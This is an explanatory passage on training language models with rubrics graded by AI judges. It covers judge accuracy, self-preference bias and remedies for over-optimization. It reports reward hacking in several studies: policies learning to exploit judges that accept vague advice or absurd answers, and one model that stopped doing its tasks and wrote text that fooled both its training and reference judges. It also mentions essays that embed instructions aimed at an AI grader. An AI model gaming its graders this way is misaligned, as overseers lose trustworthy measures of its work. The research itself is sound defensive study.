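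High reliability doesn't guarantee that grades are correct, and a shared bias can even increase it. If every grader trusts confident prose, they will all pass the same confidently written mistakes. Training and calibration can make this worse if graders learn to copy one another's errors. Hosking and colleagues discovered the bias only because they checked the facts themselves instead of asking more crowdworkers. Even a careful fact check of advice about iron tablets wouldn't show whether patients understand the advice and act sensibly on it. Finding that out would take a study of patients.

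## Handing the grading to an AI judge

Training needs more grades than people can supply, so an AI judge usually applies the rubric. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the data company Scale AI on about 12,500 medical prompts. An AI judge graded about a million replies, each against roughly 26 criteria, and the training run took a day and a half.

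### What the judge receives and returns

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues gave theirs the user's request, the reply and the numbered criteria. For each criterion, it had to return a short explanation followed by "true" or "false". Suppose a reply about iron tablets says that cramps are common, suggests taking the tablets with food, and tells the patient to see a doctor if worried. The judge might return this:

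| Criterion | Explanation | Met |
|---|---|---|
| States that iron can upset the stomach | The reply says that cramps are common. | true |
| Tells the patient to get urgent help for severe stomach pain or vomiting blood | The reply mentions a doctor but neither symptom. | false |
| Recommends doubling the next dose | The reply doesn't suggest a double dose. | false |

The last "false" is good for the reply because the criterion describes a fault. A judge can easily confuse "doesn't meet this criterion" with "is a bad reply", so the instructions include examples of the difference. Under the same instructions, a reply meets a criterion only if it satisfies every part of it.

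An ordinary program then adds up the points, so the judge doesn't need to see the weights. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) withheld them from the judge when they used HealthBench in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

Marking all the criteria at once saves a lot of money, because each of 26 separate requests would have to include the reply. It seems to lose little accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges mark medical criteria one at a time, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

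### Checking the judge against people

The basic way to test a judge is to compare its marks with those of qualified people on the same criteria and replies, as OpenAI did with physicians for HealthBench. Expert marks are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues first compared candidate judges with a panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which decided each criterion by majority vote. Both graded a small model's replies to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, collected before the model had any rubric training.

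| Judge | Agreed with panel: medical | Agreed with panel: science | Wrongly credited: medical | Wrongly credited: science | Wrongly withheld: medical | Wrongly withheld: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
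| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The error rates are shares of all criteria, including those the replies met, which makes the weakest judge look better than it is. If the replies failed 70 of every 100 medical criteria, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed more than half of those 70. Because it gave credit so freely, it rarely denied credit for a criterion that a reply had met.

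Each panel member agreed with the other two at least 95% of the time, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also had judges mark about 3,200 medical criteria that experts had already marked. On macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, the panel members scored 0.80 or 0.81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76. The science results were similar.

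The experts' marks therefore confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B. A judge that agrees with the panel 92% of the time may agree with doctors much less often. These tests used replies from older models and different rubrics, so they measure the judges' general skill at marking, not their accuracy on the replies in the training runs.

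### Why wrongly granted credit does more harm

In training, giving credit by mistake is worse than withholding it by mistake. Suppose four replies about iron tablets are equally good and all leave out the urgent symptoms. An accurate judge gives them the same score, so they give GRPO no training signal. If the judge wrongly credits one with covering the symptoms because it says "see a doctor if you're worried", GRPO gives that reply an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

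Now suppose all four replies list the symptoms, but the judge misses them in one reply because of an unusual phrase. That reply gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58. The two errors are equally large in a single step, but over many steps the first happens more often, because it makes the vague advice more common and so gives the judge more chances to repeat its mistake. The second mostly disappears as the unusual phrase becomes rarer, and the model still learns to list the symptoms in plainer words.

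Withholding credit does harm if the judge rejects every good way of meeting a criterion, because the model then can't learn to meet it. But GPT-OSS-20B is probably a better judge for training than GPT-5-mini. The two agree with the panel nearly equally often overall, but GPT-5-mini wrongly credits about 50% more criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their runs, wrong credits made up a growing share of new credits.

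The researchers had other models sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the reply included only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply had only implied or had left out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted something related but different, such as general advice to see a doctor in place of specific symptoms. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several requirements should prevent some of these mistakes.

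### Order and length

A judge that compares two replies may favor one because of its position, first or second. The usual precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. Pombal and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie if the judge chose different winners in the two orders. This stops the order from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judgments, and a judge that always picked the first reply would produce only ties. Grading a single reply with a rubric avoids order bias.

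Length can also inflate scores when the judge uses a rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models write missing sections of scientific papers. Without a length limit, the models wrote up to two or three times as much as the human authors, which tended to raise their rubric scores. This can happen even if the judge has no bias toward long texts, because most criteria reward a text for containing something, and every extra sentence is another chance to contain it. The researchers therefore asked for sections within about 15% of the original's length.

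### Do judges favor their own writing?

A judge may also be lenient toward replies it wrote itself. This is hard to measure on judgment tasks, where a strong model might prefer its own replies because they are better. Pombal and colleagues therefore began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. Looking only at criteria that replies had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own replies with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

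On the writing instructions, 11 of 12 judges were more lenient toward their own work, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, GPT-5 marked 97% of the tests correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself.

For HealthBench, the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges as the reference. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. It affected faults and subjective matters such as communication more than accuracy. The bias can also work against the judge, as with Llama 4 Maverick, which was about 30% less likely to wrongly pass its own replies than those of other models.

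Part of the apparent bias may be poor judging. A model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to recognize wrong solutions to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers and on another model's. After this control, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured. GPT-5's twentyfold figure probably includes some poor judging, because the problems it failed were presumably harder than those that weaker models failed. Pombal and colleagues report that a preference remains after they control for difficulty.

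*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. The harmful bias, in which a judge prefers its own answer even when it is worse, was most persistent on tasks that the judge itself did badly.

According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), AI judges give higher scores to text that resembles what they would write, so they also favor other models from their own family. The paper suggests reserving one family of models for judging. This may not remove the bias, because different families are trained on much of the same text.

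### Meta's study of AI-sounding writing

If AI judges favor text that resembles their own, they may underrate writing by human experts. Li and colleagues at Meta tested this, posting their first results in September 2026 and the full paper, *Aligning Autoresearch*, in October. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged each replacement against the original, in both orders.

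The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which model judged it. The researchers also tried a standard rubric method, in which GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each section. With these rubrics, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

The first rubrics in the study were mostly lists of the paper's claims, methods and results. Writers deliberately leave most of these until after the introduction, so the original introduction lost points. The models often wrote a short version of the whole paper, which met more of the criteria.

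The remedy was to change the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher:

1. An AI writes rubrics from the current instructions, and a judge uses them to score expert and AI-written sections.
2. Another AI reads the instructions, the average gap between the scores, and the cases where the AI-written section won.
3. It revises the instructions to widen the gap in the experts' favor, for reasons of real quality and not superficial signs of who wrote the text.
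4. The process repeats, with a limit on the length of the instructions so that they can't simply accumulate requirements.

The researchers used eight papers for this and five others to check the result. On those five, the experts' sections initially scored 4.2 points lower than the AI-written ones and, at best, ended up scoring 2.76 points higher. The new rubrics rewarded sections for serving their specific purpose, selecting material well and being concise.

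The rubrics might reward writing for sounding human rather than for being good. To test this, the researchers used them to score human papers of varying quality. Well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, average ones 0.95 higher and poorly written ones 0.37 higher. The rubrics therefore respond to quality. But even the poorly written papers outscored GPT-5.6, which suggests that some of the advantage may come from sounding human.

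Li and colleagues next trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, with GRPO on these rubrics. Training on one set of rubrics wasn't enough. After the first round, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, on a scale where the human original scores 10, but its score on a newer set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The researchers therefore repeated the whole process, writing new rubrics against the trained model each time, and counted only its lowest score on any of three sets. They did the same for stories and Wikipedia articles, with one round each:

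| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The gains are large for stories but small for Wikipedia, and the researchers attribute the small gains partly to a weak training judge. The scores also somewhat favor the trained model, because it had trained on the story and Wikipedia rubrics and on two of the three sets of paper rubrics.

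Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence for this is 38 judgments, all made by the researchers. They preferred the trained model's text to the untrained model's 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories, without being told which model had written which text.

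Splits that lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the training probably did improve the writing by the researchers' standards. But these comparisons didn't include human originals or stronger models, so they don't show that the trained model writes as well as an expert. The claim that the judges were wrong depends on the original sections being better than the AI-written ones. That is a reasonable assumption for well-written papers, but the study didn't have people confirm it.

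### AI judges in schools

AI judges look much better on pupils' writing. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, first had models give each piece a mark. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with the human consensus. The company had far more success when it asked them which of two pieces was better.

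Schools Week reports that in an early trial with 5,251 pupils at 44 secondary schools, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the previous assessment of that age group. A later assessment covered about 70,000 pieces from 177 British schools, and the AI agreed with 83% of 133,983 teacher decisions. Most disagreements involved pieces of similar quality. In only 324 decisions, or 0.24%, did the AI and the teacher disagree about pieces more than 80 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700.

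No More Marking has an interest in the result, and the company itself decided that people were to blame for the biggest disagreements. Still, the sample is very large, and the agreement is close to what the company usually finds between teachers.

These results are compatible with Meta's. The pupils' work varied widely in quality, which makes comparisons easier, and an AI's preference for its own writing matters little if pupils wrote all the texts. Meta's judges compared skilled human writing with fluent AI writing. Success in schools therefore doesn't show that the same judges would work well in training.

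Pupils also get few chances to learn what the AI judge rewards, but some might try to trick it. One reader asked No More Marking whether a pupil could write an instruction to the judge into an essay, such as a demand for full marks. The company replied that teachers would notice. It recommends that teachers make 10% of the judgments, which is enough for them to see every piece twice.

### Choosing and supervising a judge

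AI grading is much cheaper than human grading. RAND, an American research institute, found that its best rubric-based grader matched a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost and time. But training needs so many grades that price differences between AI judges matter too. Mahmoud and colleagues say GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

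Gunjal and colleagues found that a good rubric reduces the need for a large judge. Even with a good rubric, though, a small judge misses some differences in quality. When Meta's researchers gave the improved rubrics for stories and Wikipedia sections to several judges, only the smallest, Qwen3.5-27B, still ranked the AI-written text higher.

A panel of judges costs several times as much as one judge, and it helps only with mistakes its members don't share. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than drawing them from different model families. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as failed only if all three judges on a panel rejected it, and the resulting marks agreed with those of medical experts no better than a single judge's did.

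Judges can share serious mistakes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a case where three judges compared two research reports, and a third of the rubric's points were for explaining why one training method beats another. One report explained this fully and the other not at all, but all three judges preferred the one without the explanation, which had newer citations and more concrete figures. Judges from every family made this kind of mistake about equally often, so a panel wouldn't have helped. For most developers, it makes sense to train with one good judge and use a panel for periodic checks.

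It is less clear whether a judge should reason at length before giving a verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on writing instructions. Long reasoning may help mainly when the judge has to work out the right answer for itself. A short explanation is useful either way, because a person can read it to see why the judge gave credit.

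A program is also better than a judge at measuring some features of writing. In Meta's story experiment, the average sentence grew from 13 to 27 words during training, while the human authors averaged 17. The rubric score rose anyway. When the researchers added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and similar features, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score did not drop.

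People still have to check the judge during training, because a judge that marked the original model's replies accurately may do worse once training has changed them. The most useful check is to have experts mark a random sample of criteria that the judge recently credited, without seeing its verdicts. If 10% of the credits are wrong, a sample of 200 will usually estimate the error rate to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice if the rate doubles before the next check.

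## How training exploits a judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes matter most on tasks the model is still poor at. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 answers a model writes are good. An AI judge passes all 10, but it also passes 5% of the 990 bad ones, or about 50. The judge has marked 95% of the answers correctly, but only 10 of the roughly 60 it rewards are good, or about 17%. If half of the model's answers were good, the same judge would pass 500 good ones and 25 bad ones, so 95% of the rewarded answers would be good.

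Even at 17%, the model can still learn if the mistakes are random. If every bad answer has a 5% chance of passing, a good answer earns an average reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0.05, so training favors the good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random mistakes mostly just slow learning, as long as good answers pass more often than bad ones. If bad answers pass more often, training makes the model worse. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors, the boundary between improving and getting worse was where the theory predicted.

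But AI judges tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose the judge passes every bad answer that contains a reassuring phrase, and 5% of the bad answers contain it. The error rate is the same as before, but a bad answer with the phrase now gets the same reward as a good one, and the model writes about five such answers for every good one. Training will probably teach the model to use the phrase, which is a form of reward hacking.

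### Which mistakes training exploits first

Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often each happens before training and multiplied the two rates. In 10,000 attempts, a kind of bad answer that the model writes once and the judge accepts 90% of the time would earn about one reward. A kind that the model writes 100 times and the judge accepts only 30% of the time would earn about 30.

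The researchers tested this on math problems, with AI judges that compared the model's answer to the correct one. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The original model almost never wrote these (19 times in 174,760 answers), so for most runs the researchers first taught it to write 14 kinds of them at various low rates. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first kind it exploited was the one with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

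All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the original model had solved about one time in six. On hard problems, a bad answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, and GRPO gave such answers about 2.6 times the advantage they got on easy problems.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, the model exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

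These were math problems with planted bad answers, so the rule still needs testing on rubrics. If it holds there, a judge that gives credit for vague advice like "see a doctor if you're worried" is a bigger problem than one that gives credit for something bizarre, because models often write vague advice.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead deliberately built a flaw into the judge. They added a bonus to the rubric score whenever a reply had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to earn the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between training steps 68 and 478, and sooner for features that already tended to appear in good replies, possibly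 because training reinforced those features along with the good work.

Training on medical conversations raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with an added bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

### Over-optimization

Training against an imperfect judge usually improves a model at first. If training goes on too long, the proxy score, given by the judge used in training, keeps rising while real quality falls. This is called over-optimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

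*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how training exploits a judge's mistakes. Having people grade answers throughout dozens of training runs would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model at OpenAI instead. It chose between pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and used the large model's score as their measure of real quality.

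The reference score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The simplest case involves no training of the language model, which just writes *n* answers while the smaller reward model picks the best. The reference score then follows this formula:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model normally writes. It is the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence. The constant *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* is how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce that rate. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a *d* of about 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. The researchers worked out the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up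 to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the *d* inside the parentheses becomes log *d*. This makes the decline more gradual, but training also moves the model much further from its starting point.

Simple random noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an average of half a point of true quality, so average quality never falls as the proxy score rises. Since the reference score did fall, the reward model's mistakes must have been more harmful than random noise, such as consistently overrating certain answers.

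Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found that the common penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports finding no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, so developers can't use its results to calculate how much training a given dataset will support. It also cites evidence that quality rises and then falls even when developers train directly on preference data without a reward model.

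### How much new credit is false?

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for over-optimization in their rubric training runs on medicine and science, which used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, the training judge and their three-model panel graded the model's replies to 300 prompts it hadn't trained on.

To measure how much of the model's apparent progress was real, the researchers took all the criteria that the training judge credited at one check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The rate probably understates the problem, because a criterion isn't counted as exploited if even one panel member approves it.

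| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was false. Starting with a more capable model didn't prevent this. In medicine, models about two and four times as large also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

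The exploitation rate can rise without the model getting worse. When real improvements become rare, false credits make up a larger share of the credits that remain, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. HealthBench scores are better evidence of a decline. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the model reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact step at which the score peaked means little.

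The judges kept making the same three kinds of mistake, in proportions that barely changed during training. These invented examples for the iron tablets show what a model could learn from each:

| The judge's mistake | Criterion | Reply that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | Suggests taking the tablets with food and avoiding tea at the same time | "Try taking them with food." |
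| Credits something unstated | Explains that iron can turn stools black and that this is harmless | "Some changes in digestion are normal." |
| Takes a matching topic for the required claim | Warns that an iron overdose can kill a small child | "Store your tablets safely." |

The model is most likely to learn the shortcut in the third reply, because "Store your tablets safely" fits almost any question about medicine. Training can reinforce that advice on thousands of prompts, while the warning about iron and children is right for only a few.

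### A warning sign that needs no judge

Grading by a panel of strong models is expensive, so Mahmoud's team also developed a check that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it works like this:

1. Show the policy a prompt together with its rubric, and have it write 10 answers.
2. Measure how probable the policy finds the text of those answers when it can see the rubric.
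3. Measure how probable it finds the same text when it sees only the prompt, as in training.
4. Subtract the average logarithm of the probabilities in step 2 from the average in step 3.

Suppose the model gives each piece of text a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or about −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.50, the gap shrinks to about −0.18. A gap closer to zero means the model has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

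This is a useful target because the model answers much better when it can see the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave the original model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, this happened around the middle of training, and the gap then stopped closing or widened again. The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop. The gap takes few resources to measure and can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't be used to identify which credits are false.

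### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured a steeper decline and tried to prevent it. They trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from other datasets. Claude's grade served as the reference score.

With ordinary rubric training, the largest medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score rose to 72%. In science, the reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. By then every science answer was the maximum length, and much of the text was repeated headings and lists that met the structure criteria but had little content.

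Strictness alone would make the reference judge's scores lower throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while the proxy score rose. The researchers can't rule out that Claude became less accurate as the answers changed, but the repetitive answers suggest that the decline was real.

One remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the score at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt get the same shortened rubric, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still marks every criterion in a single request, and the program ignores the marks for the dropped criteria, so the method adds almost no computation.

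To see why this might help, suppose two replies each score 6 points above their group's average. One gains all 6 points from a single criterion, perhaps by exploiting a mistake. The other gains 1 point on each of six criteria. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both replies lead by 3 points on average, but the first reply's lead is either 6 or 0, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4. The first reply's reward is therefore much noisier, and noise slows learning. Yang's team offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

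The same arithmetic suggests why dropout only slows the decline. The trick still earns as much as broad improvement on average, so training can still learn it. These are the results for the largest model:

| Criteria dropped | Science, highest reference score | Science, fall by step 600 | Medicine, average reference score in steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 21.5 points | 28.2% |
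| About 30% | 69.4% | 18.0 points | 29.2% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 16.4 points | 30.1% |

Both science models trained with dropout finished near 53%, compared with 46% for the one without. But stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a model at 67.5%, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. Dropout may also have raised the peak slightly, but with one run per setting this could be chance.

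Dropping 60% of the criteria worked worse in medicine than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Near-duplicates also weaken the method, because if two criteria test the same thing and the program drops each independently half of the time, it drops both in only a quarter of the steps. When Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, the reference score rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

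They also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. This did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. Developers could combine this with dropout.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A more careful judge should be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained two kinds of judge to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also supplied the reference score. One kind gave a score immediately, and the other wrote out its reasoning first.

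Judges that reasoned and judges that didn't had very different effects in training, though they had looked about equally good beforehand. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, the best judge that reasoned scored 89.3 and the best that didn't scored 87.8.

Every model trained with a judge that didn't reason eventually over-optimized. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. Penalizing the model for drifting from the original model didn't help, and neither did giving the judge a rubric for each request, although the rubrics raised agreement to 89.7.

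With the reasoning judges, the reference score kept rising, and after 700 to 1,000 steps it rose sharply. But when the researchers read roughly 100 answers from one of the models, they found it was no longer doing the tasks. It had learned to write text that misled the judge into giving high scores, and the same text misled GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers tried several warnings in GPT-OSS-120B's instructions, but none worked.

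The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing section of ArenaHard, GPT-4.1 picked the responses of this model, which has only 8 billion parameters, over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A rising reference score therefore doesn't prove improvement, since the reference judge may share the training judge's weaknesses. Mahmoud's result with the strong judge is also less reassuring, because that judge was GPT-OSS-120B too. The exploitation rate stayed flat, but over fewer than 500 steps, and the sharp rise in Liu's experiment came after 700. The experiments differ in many other ways, so longer rubric training might not produce the same sharp rise, but Mahmoud's result doesn't show that a strong judge stays reliable indefinitely.

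Reasoning judges also had to learn from examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained them on the reference scores alone, the models trained with those judges over-optimized in the usual way.

### Updating the judge with fresh feedback

A fixed judge has never seen the kinds of answers that training will produce. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore updated the judge during training:

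1. Train the policy against the current judge.
2. Have an expert grade a small sample of answers regularly, and stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Collect the expert's written criticism of the policy's latest answers.
4. Use the criticism to improve the judge, then continue training.

They tried this on two tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety research. Each model also served as its own first judge. The expert in each task was a stronger model rather than a person: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans.

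They measured success as a share of the improvement they got by training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The savings below are in the number of answers the expert had to grade:

| How they updated the judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No update, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions or examples in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer grades |
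| Further training on the expert's feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer grades, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer grades |

Changing the judge's prompt helped with stories, but only for the first update or two, and it did no better than the original judge on research plans. Training the judge worked much better. The trained judges were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for signs of over-optimization.

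When the judge was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, the model over-optimized against it within 200 steps of every update. A judge trained only on the expert's written comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. Comments probably help because the judge can't learn from a score of 60 whether a story's problem is its plot or its clichés.

The method needs far less expert feedback than having the expert grade every answer, but it still needs a lot. For stories, the version of judge training that used the least feedback took 3,000 expert critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. A human editor who spent 15 minutes per story would need 750 hours for the first batch alone. People would also disagree with one another more than a single model disagrees with itself, and Ye and Benton acknowledge that real expert preferences are more complicated.

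The 100% mark is also only a score from an AI judge. Training directly on the expert's scores for too long made the answers too similar, so the researchers stopped it early and counted the score at that point as 100%.

### When to stop, and what else to pay for

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but a developer can't just copy the stopping point from a previous run. Ye and Benton found that it varied a lot even between runs with the same data. DeepSeek limited its use of reward models to 400 steps, but that number suits its own models and data. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization hard to reverse, so a developer should save copies of the model throughout training and return to the best one.

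Using a reference judge to find the best copy is affordable. Mahmoud's medical runs produced about 53,000 replies every 25 steps. Grading 300 replies every 25 steps with a judge that costs 20 times as much per reply, roughly the price ratio between Yang's two judges, would add about 11% to the grading bill.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the reference score peaks | Occasional grading by a stronger judge | The model stops improving, and the reference judge can be fooled |
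| Stop when the self-internalization gap stops closing | Some extra computing, but no grading | The model stops improving, and few runs have tested the signal |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | Quality still declines, only more slowly |
| A stronger training judge | A higher price for every grade | 15–28% of new credit was still false |
| A reasoning judge | In Liu's setup, as many servers as the policy itself | The model can learn to mislead the training and reference judges together |
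| Fresh expert feedback | Thousands of expert critiques | Nobody has shown that it works as well with human experts |

For most developers, it makes sense to start with the best judge they can afford, add Rubric Dropout because it is nearly free, and use a reference judge from a different model family to decide when to stop training. Fresh expert feedback is worth paying for when the model's peak performance isn't good enough, because it is the only remedy in the table that lets training continue by correcting the judge's mistakes as they appear.

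Someone should also read a sample of the answers at every check, especially after a sudden jump in the scores. In Liu's experiment, reading about 100 answers revealed a failure that did not show in the scores. A reader may also notice that the judge is applying the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important, a problem that none of these remedies would fix.

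## What models learn from what the grading leaves out

Training can make a model worse even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, because no rubric lists everything that matters in an answer. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in the medical model they had trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models compared the medical model's answers to 500 prompts before and after rubric training, once with the rubric and once without it.

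With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. When they had no rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
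|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

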